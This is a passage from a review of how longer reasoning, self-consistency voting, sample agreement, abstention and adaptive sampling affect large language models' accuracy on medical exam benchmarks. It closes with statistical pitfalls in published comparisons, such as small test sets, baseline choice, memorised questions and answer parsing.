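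Two worked examples show how forced or lengthy thinking fails. One question depended on knowing that the anterior ethmoidal artery, a small vessel supplying part of the nose, belongs to the internal carotid system. The 7B model trained on 1,000 examples did not produce this fact and answered incorrectly. The other two models recalled it and answered correctly after much shorter reasoning.

The other question described a ten-year-old girl with Turner syndrome whose kidneys had joined at their lower ends. It asked which structure would have stopped them from rising to their normal position in the embryo. The answer is the inferior mesenteric artery, which crosses in front of the joined part. The model reached this answer in about 250 tokens. After the program forced it to continue, it wrongly identified the superior mesenteric artery as the obstruction and abandoned the correct answer.

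Huang and colleagues conclude that missing or false knowledge limits what longer thinking can do in medicine. A model can often find a slip in maths by redoing the calculation, but it can't work out the origin of an artery that way. If its memory is wrong, it will check a right answer against a false fact. This agrees with the results showing that reasoning models recover facts they have stored far more often than facts they haven't.

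But the two cases are illustrations, and the paper doesn't count how often "Wait" corrected an answer or made it wrong. It also doesn't show whether the weaker 7B model lacked the fact about the ethmoidal artery or failed to recall it. The better 7B model started from the same network and was trained on more examples, which could have taught it the fact or made it easier to recall. Asking both models directly where the artery comes from would help tell these apart. Supplying the fact in the prompt would show whether the weaker model could have reasoned correctly with it.

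The training may also have taught models habits that suit exams better than hospital work. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) introduces *MR-Bench*, a test based on real clinical records. The result reversed on this test, where the version of m1-7B trained on 23,000 examples scored below the model it started from.

### One long chain or several shorter ones

A model can use a fixed number of tokens for one long line of reasoning, or for several shorter ones followed by a vote on their answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on maths problems, using three small reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

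Lengthening the smallest model's single chain with the "Wait" method raised its GSM8K score from 82.2% at its normal 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, but the score fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Dividing the same 16,000 tokens among separate attempts and taking a vote gave about 92%. That budget allows some forty attempts of normal length, so the comparison is between a large vote and a chain forty times longer than the model would choose. It doesn't rule out moderate lengthening, which added 5 points at 1,100 tokens.

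Ghosal and colleagues argue that even this early gain is partly an illusion. They treat a model's answers as points on a line, spread in a bell curve with variance s² around the model's own average. The reward is another bell curve, with variance r², around the right answer. If the two centres are a distance d apart, the expected reward is

exp(−d² ÷ 2(s² + r²)) ÷ √(2π(s² + r²))

This is highest when s² + r² = d². Spreading out a model's answers therefore helps at first if they cluster far from the right one, because some land nearer to it by luck, but hurts as the spread keeps growing. If the answers are already close, more spread only hurts. Consistent with this, forcing the smallest model to think for about 6,100 tokens on GSM8K raised the entropy of its final answers, a measure of how much they vary, from 0.23 to 2.79.

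The theory doesn't fit multiple-choice exams well. If longer thinking only replaced some answers with random picks among four options, accuracy would fall towards 25% for any model that started above it. This could explain why accuracy eventually falls, but not why m1's accuracy rose as its thinking budget grew.

The nearest medical comparison had mixed results. In Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula's experiments, a vote over five samples used about as many tokens as their longest reflection. Voting did better for all five models when the prompt supplied the abstract, but long reflection did better in 14 of 15 comparisons when the models had to answer from memory. Some of the baselines were doubtful, and the Gemma models they used were not reasoning models, so it is still unclear which method works better for models that think at length by default.

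Length may help in choosing among several attempts. *The Virtues of Brevity* (2025) reports that taking the shortest of several solutions from a reasoning model matched or beat voting on difficult general benchmarks. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) also describes shorter answers as more accurate on average, and cites cases in which a model reached the right answer but abandoned it for a longer, wrong line of reasoning. Neither result comes from medical questions.

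In *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues found that reasoning models generally wrote more tokens on medical questions they got wrong, but that giving a model more time raised its scores overall. Hard questions probably cause both the length and the errors, so the link between them doesn't show that long thinking causes errors. Choosing the shortest of several answers to the same question avoids this problem, because the difficulty is the same for all of them.

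### What recent models have shown

A search in December 2026 found no published study that varies reasoning effort, voting or self-review on medical questions for OpenAI's GPT-6 series, Anthropic's Claude 5 series or Google's Gemini 4. The closest evidence comes from open models and slightly older commercial ones.

OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, so the effect of effort can be tested within one model. Warner and colleagues ran the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions at all three settings. More effort improved scores on nearly every medical test set. The exceptions were PubMedQA, where other ways of adding inference-time work have also given disappointing results, and MedHALT-NOTA, which tests whether a model can recognise that none of the listed answers is right. The overall improvement from medium to high was modest. The larger version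 rose from 0.577 to 0.587 on a scale based on how often a model outscores the others.

Models also differ greatly in how much they write. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 used fewer than 500 tokens per question at medium effort, while the open model GLM 4.7 used more than 2,700 and scored slightly lower than either. Five answers from GPT-5.2 would therefore take fewer tokens than one from GLM 4.7. A token limit found for one model, such as m1's 4,000, is a poor guide for another.

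Recent models can still change their answers when the options are shuffled. On M-ARC, a small set of clinical questions, Grok 4's accuracy varied by 11 points across different option orders but by only 2 points when Warner and colleagues repeated the same order. For GPT-5.1, the figures were 5 and 3 points. Voting over shuffled orders might therefore help Grok 4 considerably and GPT-5.1 much less, although Warner and colleagues did not test this.

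Voting added little in the radiology experiment by Wind and colleagues, but this result is weaker evidence about reasoning models than it first appears. DeepSeek-R1 had only three votes, and models without trained reasoning were limited to 10 tokens, so their votes counted answers given without written reasoning.

Current scores leave little to gain on the older exams. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested fourteen models in September 2026, taking one answer per question at a temperature of zero. The best four included these three:

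| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 83.8% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 82.4% | 76.0% | 87.5% |

These scores on MedQA and MedMCQA are no higher than those o1-preview reached two years earlier. Small models have gained much more. Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA, 16 points above the similarly sized m1-7B.

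Nananukul and Kejriwal also took a vote among twelve of the models. The vote scored 88.0% across all four sets, against 88.3% for the best single model, at ten times the cost. Even the best group of four models, picked after seeing the results, reached 89.4%. All twelve models missed 107 of the 3,076 questions, and on 94 of those at least eight chose the same wrong answer. The researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the 107, and it judged the official answer wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65.

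Models have much more room to improve when questions come without answer options, though free-text answers are harder to combine by voting. On the three sets with written answers, the twelve models averaged 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without them. The MR-Bench questions from clinical records are also far from solved. A group of leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with thinking switched on, reached only about 60%.

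## Can disagreement between samples show where extra work is needed?

When samples disagree on a medical question, the model is more likely to be wrong, but disagreement can't reveal an error that every sample shares. Disagreement is useful for deciding which answers a person should check and when to stop sampling. Having the same model do more work on questions where samples disagree has so far added little accuracy.

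### Agreement as a measure of confidence

A vote produces both an answer and the share of samples that chose it. If all five samples on the calcium question choose the parathyroid gland, the answer deserves more trust than if only three do. This share can be useful even when voting doesn't improve accuracy.

In selective prediction, a system answers only when agreement reaches a set threshold and passes the remaining questions to a person or another source. A higher threshold usually makes its answers more accurate, but the system answers fewer questions.

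Singhal and colleagues used agreement among 41 samples per question to decide which of Flan-PaLM's MedQA answers to withhold. When they withheld the 45% with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%, compared with the 67.6% they reported for the full set. If the full-set score with 41 samples was about the same, about half (49%) of the withheld answers were right.

In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula counted how many different options appeared among five samples for each of 7,200 four-option questions across their Gemma and MedGemma models.

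| Different options among five samples | Share of right final answers | Share of wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| One (full agreement) | 15.3% | 0.7% |
| Two | 48.9% | 24.0% |
| Three or four | 35.8% | 75.3% |

Full agreement was about 22 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones, but it was rare even among the right ones. The count is also crude because it doesn't distinguish a four-to-one split from a three-to-two split. Since the table pools five models, some of the pattern may exist only because the weaker models disagreed more and made more mistakes. A test within one model avoids this problem.

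In *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, Hanss, Sarma and colleagues (2025) asked each model 150 five-option questions from a board-exam review book, repeating every question ten times. GPT-4 got 84.0% right on the first attempt. It gave the same answer all ten times on 90% of the questions it got right and 25% of those it got wrong, or about 113 right answers and 6 wrong ones. A system that answered only those questions would be right about 95% of the time and would leave about a fifth of the questions unanswered. GPT-4o's results were similar.

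The ten attempts weren't independent because, from the second attempt on, the prompt listed the model's earlier answers. Hanss and colleagues did this to encourage variation, but it might also have led the models to repeat those answers.

Asking the models how confident they were worked much worse. Before answering, GPT-4o rated its chance of success above 70 out of 100 on every question, including the ones it got wrong. GPT-4 rated its chance below 20 on most questions, whether it got them right or wrong. Neither model's ratings correlated with its accuracy.

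Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, also found agreement more informative than stated confidence. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A useless signal has an AUROC of 50% and a perfect one 100%. For the small open model Qwen3-8B on MedQA, the AUROC was 67.7% for agreement among eight samples and 58.5% for stated confidence.

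### Letting a model decline to answer

A simpler approach is to add "abstain" to the answer options. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain*, using MedQA and questions from AMBOSS, a commercial question bank. In some versions, they had a language model remove details needed to reach the answer.

The study measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, using the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options instead of repeated sampling. This method uses a calibration set to choose a cut-off, so that the options that pass it include the right answer at least 90% of the time. The more options pass, the more uncertain the model is about the question. Models that left more options per question were generally less accurate.

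The models rarely used the option to abstain when they should have. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was appropriate for 78% of a sample of questions with missing details, but the models abstained on only 13% of those. When a model did abstain, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time, which Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that models rarely abstain without need. This result doesn't show that the models could tell when to abstain, because abstaining on random questions from this sample would have been right 78% of the time. The percentages would fit a sample of only 49 questions with seven abstentions, so they may be very imprecise.

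Chain-of-thought prompting barely changed how often models abstained, and turning on thinking mode made Qwen models abstain slightly less often. Relying on models to abstain on their own is therefore a poor substitute for an external rule that acts on their uncertainty.

### When every sample is wrong

Checking for disagreement between samples can't catch an error that they all make. Wang and colleagues counted how often eight samples from Qwen3-8B all gave the same answer, and how often that shared answer was wrong. Here, MMLU-Pro refers only to that benchmark's medical questions.

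| Question set | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedXpertQA, a unanimous answer was far more likely to be wrong than right. An agreement threshold that works on ordinary exam questions could therefore be dangerous on specialist ones.

One MedQA question described a patient who developed fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia after a week in hospital with a stroke. All eight samples gave *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught outside hospital, as the answer. None accounted for the week in hospital, which made *Staphylococcus aureus*, the official answer, more likely. One sample carefully ruled out tuberculosis and another bacterium before giving the same wrong answer.

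More accurate models seem to give the same wrong answer in every sample for a larger share of their errors. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, had a model analyse each MedQA question three times, each time in the role of a different specialist. By their figures, all three analyses gave the same wrong answer in about 33% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B (majority-vote accuracy 66.5%), 52% of those by Qwen3-32B (84.1%) and 58% of those by Llama-3.3-70B (90.7%). On a set of Vietnamese medical questions, the shares were about 28%, 49% and 62%, but the link with accuracy was looser because Qwen3-32B was slightly more accurate than Llama-3.3-70B. As models improve, checking for disagreement may therefore miss a larger share of their remaining errors.

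Outside evidence can expose some of these errors. For each unanimous MedQA answer, Wang and colleagues had the model search for documents that might contradict it, then answer eight more times with those documents in the prompt. In the pneumonia case, all eight new samples were right. Overall, the majority answer changed for 14.0% of the wrong answers and 4.2% of the right ones. Far more of the 746 answers were right than wrong, so about 14 wrong answers and 27 right ones changed.

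Adopting the new answers would therefore have lowered accuracy. But about a third of the answers that changed had been wrong, compared with 13.4% of all the unanimous answers, so a change was a useful warning. The check was slow, taking a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 for answering. When the prompt asked the model to reconsider but supplied no documents, none of the 746 majority answers changed.

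Consistent answers can also come with poor explanations. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found a negative correlation (−0.47) between how consistently six models answered clinical questions and how their stated reasoning scored for faithfulness. Two of the models agreed on 94% of answers but shared only 9.3% of the clinical concepts they cited.

### Agreement after discussion

Agreement is informative only if the samples are reasonably independent. Nguyen and colleagues tested letting the three specialists consult each other. After the separate analyses, the model wrote a short summary of all three. Each specialist read it and voted again, and a last call to the model produced the final answer. The table shows how well agreement detected wrong answers, measured by AUROC. The first column of figures comes from an ordinary vote over five chain-of-thought samples.

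| Question set | Model | Five independent samples | Three specialists before consulting | Three specialists after consulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Qwen3-32B | 78.1% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.3-70B | 74.4% | 67.8% | 57.3% |
| MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 74.1% | 66.9% | 57.2% |
| Vietnamese | Qwen3-32B | 70.2% | 65.4% | 53.6% |
| Vietnamese | Llama-3.3-70B | 65.9% | 62.5% | 55.0% |
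| Vietnamese | Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 62.1% | 56.1% |

Consultation made the specialists unanimous more often but left their level of agreement close to useless as a warning. When one specialist disagreed with the other two, it switched to their answer in 63% to 78% of cases when its own answer was wrong and in 59% to 72% when it was right. In a simulation where only wrong dissenters switched, unanimity rose just as much but agreement remained informative. The problem was therefore that the specialists gave way to the majority almost regardless of who was right, rather than consensus itself.

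With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, the error rate was 16.7% when the system answered every question. Withholding the fifth of its answers with the least agreement reduced the error rate on the rest to 10.2% using votes from before the consultation, but only to 15.5% using votes from after it. Ensemble refinement has a similar weakness, because all its refined answers come from the same earlier samples. Agreement among those earlier samples is probably the safer signal, although this experiment didn't test ensemble refinement.

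### Cost and delay

Taking a fixed number of votes multiplies the cost of every question, including easy ones. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that a direct answer takes about 20 output tokens, a reasoned answer 200 and five reasoned answers 1,000. The model also reads the question again for each sample. Counting both input and output tokens, they estimate that one reasoned answer costs about 3 times as much as a direct answer, and a five-sample vote about 15 times as much.

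Voting costs very little with a moderately sized open model. At a price of $0.10 per million tokens for Gemma 3 27B, a vote that uses 1,500 tokens costs $0.00015, or $150 for a million questions. Repeated runs cost much more with an expensive reasoning model. Four extra runs of o1-preview on MedQA added about $400.

Voting can be faster than revision because its samples can run in parallel. For the 27B model, Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula estimate that a five-sample vote would take about 9 seconds, the same as one reasoned answer. Their longest reflection setting would take about 52 seconds for a similar number of tokens as the vote. They calculated these times rather than measuring them, and assumed that the hardware can run five samples at once without slowing down. A real vote also finishes only when its longest sample does.

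### Stopping once the early samples agree

Adaptive sampling saves computation by stopping when more votes are unlikely to change the result. With five planned votes, a system can stop once one option has three, because no other option can then win. If there is only one competing wrong option, this takes an average of 3.3 samples when each sample is right 90% of the time and 4.1 when each is right 60% of the time. For the mixed set of 100 questions used earlier to illustrate voting, the average would be 3.6 samples instead of five, and the final answers would be the same.

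Looser stopping rules save more samples but can change some answers. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) traces the approach to Aggarwal and colleagues in 2023. Their method used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy, according to *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025). *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes another rule, which stops sampling when all the answers in a recent window agree.

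Newer methods also use the model's confidence in each response. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) cut the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 on five general reasoning tests, with accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote's. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 70% on GSM8K with no loss of accuracy.

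On medical questions, Nguyen and colleagues skipped the consultation whenever the three specialists agreed from the start. This reduced the average number of calls per question from nine to between 4.5 and 7.0, depending on the model and question set, and accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the full procedure. The reduction was smallest for the smallest model because its specialists disagreed most often.

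However, the full procedure was a weak baseline. With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, the shortened version scored 83.3% with 4.9 calls, while an ordinary vote scored 86.3% with five calls. Some of that gap may come from temperature, which was 0.5 for the vote and 0.3 for the specialists.

Ordinary voting should allow similar savings. In the *Unanimously Wrong* experiment, all eight samples agreed on 59% of MedQA questions. A system that stopped after three matching answers would have skipped five of the eight calls on those questions without changing any of their answers. That alone would have saved about 37% of all calls. On the other questions, the system could occasionally stop at an answer that would have lost the full vote.

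Stopping early has two other drawbacks. The system must wait for some answers before deciding whether to request more, so it loses part of the speed advantage of parallel sampling. Drawing three samples at once and the rest only if needed limits the delay to one extra wait. Agreement among fewer samples is also a less reliable sign of whether an answer is correct. For Qwen3-32B on MedQA, agreement had an AUROC of 74.0% with three samples and 78.1% with five.

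### Extra work only on contested questions

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the most direct use of disagreement. Their system took an ordinary five-sample vote and accepted the answer if at least four samples agreed. Otherwise, it sent the question to the three specialists. On MedQA, between 5% and 29% of questions went to the specialists, but accuracy differed from the vote alone by less than a point for every model. The only clear gain was 2.0 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on the Vietnamese questions.

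Disagreement identified the right questions for extra work, but the consultation did little to improve the answers. When the specialists initially split two to one, at least one of them had the right answer in 69% to 93% of cases. Yet the final answer was at best 1.6 points more accurate than the initial majority, and for Qwen3-32B on MedQA it was 3.5 points less accurate.

Other kinds of extra work might do better, especially searching for evidence the model lacks. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using disagreement among the initial votes to decide which questions go to a clinician. Their study included no clinicians, so it doesn't show how many of those questions a clinician would have answered correctly.

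## Why do published results disagree?

Many published gains and losses are small enough to be due to chance. Others depend on the study's design, because the same model outputs can show a gain or a loss under different baselines, tie-breaking rules or automated methods of extracting answers.

### Small test sets

When GPT-4o reviewed its own answers in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues, it got only two fewer questions right out of 244 on HEAD-QA (0.8 percentage points) and nine fewer out of 500 on PubMedQA (1.8 percentage points).

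The MedQA scores don't show exactly how many questions were answered correctly. A score of 87.80% is impossible on 1,273 questions without further rounding, since 1,117 right answers would give 87.75% and 1,118 would give 87.82%. If Zhan and colleagues rounded to one decimal place, GPT-4o gained 12 or 13 right answers. But all four of their MedQA scores would match whole numbers of right answers on a subset of 500 questions, where GPT-4o's gain would be only five.

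An accuracy p measured on N questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) ÷ N). For GPT-4o's 70.8% on PubMedQA before the review, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 67% to 75%.

The two PubMedQA scores need a paired test because they came from the same questions, and a question that is hard before the review is usually still hard after it. A paired test removes this shared difficulty from the comparison, but comparing two such intervals does not. If the scores had come from separate samples of questions, their difference would have a margin of about 5.7 points.

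McNemar's test does so by using only the questions on which the result changed. Let S be the number of right answers that the review spoiled and R the number of wrong ones that it repaired. If the review had no real effect on accuracy, a change in either direction would be equally likely, like a coin toss. The difference is significant at the 5% level if

(S − R)² ÷ (S + R) > 3.84

For small counts, an exact version of the test computes the coin-toss probabilities directly. Zhan and colleagues report neither S nor R, but on PubMedQA the two counts must differ by nine, and GPT-4o sent fewer than 75 answers back for revision. The p-value below is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the review had no real effect.

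| Spoiled | Repaired | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 11 | 0.15 |
| 41 | 32 | 0.35 |

The same loss of nine could therefore be strong evidence of harm or almost none, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. The loss of two on HEAD-QA cannot be significant, because even if no answers were repaired, the exact test would need at least six spoiled ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan counted 750 spoiled and 512 repaired answers for chain-of-thought, which gives a McNemar statistic of 44.9, far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84.

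Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of questions a paired test needs. If d is the share of questions on which the result changes and δ is the true difference in accuracy, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level requires about

N = 7.85 × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

If the result changes on 6% of questions, detecting a two-point gain takes about 1,170 questions and detecting a one-point gain takes about 4,700. MedQA has enough questions only for the first. With 244 questions, the gain would have to be at least 4.3 points. Even the 12,032 questions in MMLU-Pro can be too few for close comparisons. Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in its top ten were too small to meet this standard.

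### Running the same test again

A model's score can vary between identical runs of the same test. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran ten prompting strategies 30 times each on six general tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 Nano. On HotpotQA, the best strategy outscored its nearest rival in only 77% of paired runs, so a study that ran each strategy once could easily rank the two in the wrong order. Lowering the temperature to zero did not remove the variation.

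Voting had the most variable scores of the ten strategies, and its average score was lower than a single chain-of-thought's (0.23 against 0.28). This may not carry over to medical exams, because the tasks included code and sonnets, where samples rarely match exactly, which leaves few identical answers to count.

If a 500-question exam had the same mix of easy and hard questions as the invented 100-question set used earlier to illustrate voting, the number of right answers in a single run would have a standard deviation of 8.7, close to GPT-4o's loss on PubMedQA. The difference between two separate runs would have a standard deviation of about 12. The comparison by Zhan and colleagues was less noisy than one between separate runs, because the review started from the same first answers as the baseline, but they report only one run. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy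 reports, cites earlier findings that improvements reported on small benchmarks can fall within run-to-run variation.

### Baselines and unequal numbers of calls

In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, MedGemma 27B's vote on PubMedQA questions with abstracts scored half a point higher than its direct answers but 2.2 points lower than a single chain-of-thought. A paper could therefore report a small gain or a small loss from voting, depending on which baseline it used.

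The size of a gain depends on the baseline. On MedQA, Medprompt scores 8.8 points higher than GPT-4's direct answers, but only 2.2 points higher than the same procedure without the shuffled vote.

A method can also appear better because it uses more model calls. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, debate beat a single answer but lost to a vote over the same number of responses. A revision loop has an even larger unfair advantage if it stops as soon as its answer matches the answer key.

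Two methods that make the same number of calls may still use different amounts of computation. Ensemble refinement made 44 calls per question in the Med-PaLM 2 experiments, but a vote over 44 samples would use less computation, because each of the 33 refinements also reads 11 explanations. If each explanation is 200 tokens long, the refinements read about 73,000 tokens of explanations per question, although the 11 original explanations contain only 2,200 tokens.

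### Reporting the best of several methods

Singhal and colleagues reported a "best" score for Med-PaLM 2 on each question set, taken from whichever method did best there. For MMLU professional medicine, the best score was 95.2%, from direct answering, while ensemble refinement scored 92.3%. For MedQA, the best score came from a version of the model with different training. This selection raised the average over the nine sets by 1.2 points, from 85.5% for ensemble refinement alone to 86.7%. Nori and colleagues point out this practice in their comparison and use a single method for GPT-4 throughout.

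Reporting the best of several methods would raise the reported score even if all the methods were equally good. Suppose a study tests five methods on 500 questions, and each has the same true accuracy of about 71%. If their results were independent, the best score would be 2.4 points above the true accuracy on average. Methods that share a model tend to fail on the same questions, which reduces this gap. With a correlation of 0.75 between their results, the gap would be 1.2 points, about as large as many of the disputed gains.

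Summary tables can make the disagreement worse by mixing models. The table in *The economics of accuracy* lists the best MIRAGE score from 40 combinations of model and method, 80.1%, next to five models' direct-answer scores, which range from 34.6% to 59.9%. The model that reached 80.1% had scored 59.9% when answering directly, so it gained 20.2 points. Comparing its best score with the lowest direct score, which came from a different model, would give a gain of 45.5 points.

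Researchers can limit this problem by choosing methods on one group of questions and testing them on another. Nori and colleagues set aside a random 20% of every question set while they developed Medprompt. It averaged 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest, so they had probably not tuned the prompt too closely to the questions used in development. This check can't rule out that both groups were in GPT-4's training data.

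### Reading and counting the answers

Suppose a model chooses the right option on 80% of questions, but the scoring program can't read 5% of its outputs, whether or not they are correct. The model then scores 76%. If a review step restates every answer in a readable form, the score rises to 80% even though none of the answers has changed. Voting over five samples produces nearly the same gain, because it is very unlikely that all five will be unreadable.

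The opposite can happen if the second prompt makes the output harder for a program to read. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reports that rewording a medical prompt could make a model answer in ordinary prose instead of the required JSON, a structured format that programs can read. Zhan and colleagues required JSON for both the first answer and the review, so a difference in formatting errors between the two would appear as a difference in accuracy.

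How a study scores tied votes also affects its results. *Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took a vote over five samples and marked ties as wrong. In the earlier example of a four-option question with p = 0.4 and evenly spread errors, five votes raised accuracy from 40% to 51% when ties were broken at random. If ties are marked as wrong, accuracy is 39%, slightly below that of a single sample.

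### Questions the model has seen before

The public exam sets are online, so their questions may be in a model's training data. Singhal and colleagues searched the text used to train the model underlying Med-PaLM 2 and found 0.9% of the MedQA test questions, 21.4% of those in MedMCQA and 48% of those in MMLU medical genetics. On MedMCQA, Med-PaLM 2 scored 75.0% on the questions they found and 70.5% on the others. This was the only significant difference among the nine question sets, and it raised the overall MedMCQA score by about one point. They searched for the questions without their answers, so they couldn't tell how often the training text also contained the answer.

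Memorised answers can distort the measured effect of revision as well as the score. If a model gets 70 of 100 new questions right, and revision repairs 20% of its wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If the model has instead memorised the answers to 50 of the questions and gets 70% of the other 50 right, it starts with 85 right answers. The same repair and spoil rates then lower accuracy by 1.25 points, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. If revision never changes a memorised answer, accuracy rises by only 1.25 points. Voting also has less effect on memorised questions, since every sample gives the same answer.

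Researchers can look for memorisation by changing a question without changing the medicine. Wen and colleagues tested eight models on MMLU professional medicine, MedQA (in part), MedBullets and the JAMA Clinical Challenge (1,511 questions based on journal cases). On MedQA, o1 scored 91.8%, Llama-3.3-70B 71.9% and Llama-3.1-8B 55.2%. For the five larger models, they then sampled 100 questions that all five had answered correctly. For the three smaller models, they sampled from questions that all eight had answered correctly. They changed the sampled questions in three ways, each with an easier and a harder version.

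| Change | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled options | The original options in a new order | 26 options, with the extra ones taken from other questions |
| True or false | The prompt proposes an answer and lists the other options | The prompt proposes an answer and leaves out the other options |
| Right answer removed | "None of the above" takes its place | An instruction tells the model to reply "none of the above" if no option fits |

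Every model started with 100% accuracy on its sample, so its accuracy on the changed questions equals the share of its answers that stayed consistent. The larger models mostly stayed consistent when the options moved, but the smaller ones did much worse. Removing the right answer lowered accuracy substantially for every model. In the harder version, accuracy fell below 40% for most models.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the smaller models had partly memorised the answers. Those models did better on true-or-false questions than on multiple-choice questions with shuffled options, which the researchers take as a sign that the models knew the facts but repeated a memorised option. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because guessing is right half the time on a true-or-false question but at most a quarter of the time with four or more options. A model biased towards certain answer positions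 would also change its answer after a shuffle, even if it had never seen the question.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on MedQA with six models. They replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of 100 questions. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 83.8% for DeepSeek-R1, from 95.6% to 79.4% for o3-mini and from 80.9% to 42.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. The other three models lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

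Bedi and colleagues found all six drops significant using McNemar's test. DeepSeek-R1's net loss was only six questions, which is significant under the exact version of the test only if no answers changed from wrong to right. The two reasoning models lost least, but these results don't prove that the others had memorised the answers, because rejecting every listed option can be harder than recognising a good one, even for someone who has never seen the question.

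Newly written questions are a more direct check. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* (Gündoğdu Öğütlü, Solomon and Çelik, 2026) tested five models on 50 published questions and 50 new ones that did not appear in any database. With only 50 questions in each group, the difference in accuracy between the groups would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points for a single model at 90% accuracy, so it helps to analyse several models together.

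### Option order and prompt wording

Seemingly trivial changes to a prompt can change a score by more than voting does. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma 4B on MedMCQA questions with two prompts, neither of which asked for reasoning. One told the model to select the correct option and reply with just the letter, while the other contained only the question and its options. The scores were 47.6% and 43.0%, respectively. The 4.6-point difference exceeds the median gain of 3.3 points from voting on MedQA.

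Their results for option order are harder to interpret. Accuracy fell to 27.3% after a random shuffle and to 20.2% when every option moved by one place, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Yet in their voting experiment, the same model averaged 45.1% across four different orders. The model's preference for option A would by itself explain only about 2 points of a 20-point drop. The program may have compared some of the shuffled answers with the answer key for the original order. Until someone resolves the conflict, 45.1% is the safer estimate.

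### What a study needs to report

Before readers can credit a gain to voting or self-critique, they need to know:

- the accuracy of a single answer from the same model with the same prompt, with and without written reasoning
- how many wrong answers the method repaired and how many right ones it spoiled, with a paired test
- how much the scores varied over several runs
- the calls and tokens used per question, and the score of a plain vote with the same budget
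- every method and prompt the researchers tried, and whether they chose among them on separate questions
- how many outputs the program could not read at each stage, and how it handled ties
- whether the answer key played any part in deciding when to stop
- whether the gain holds on new questions and with the options in a different order
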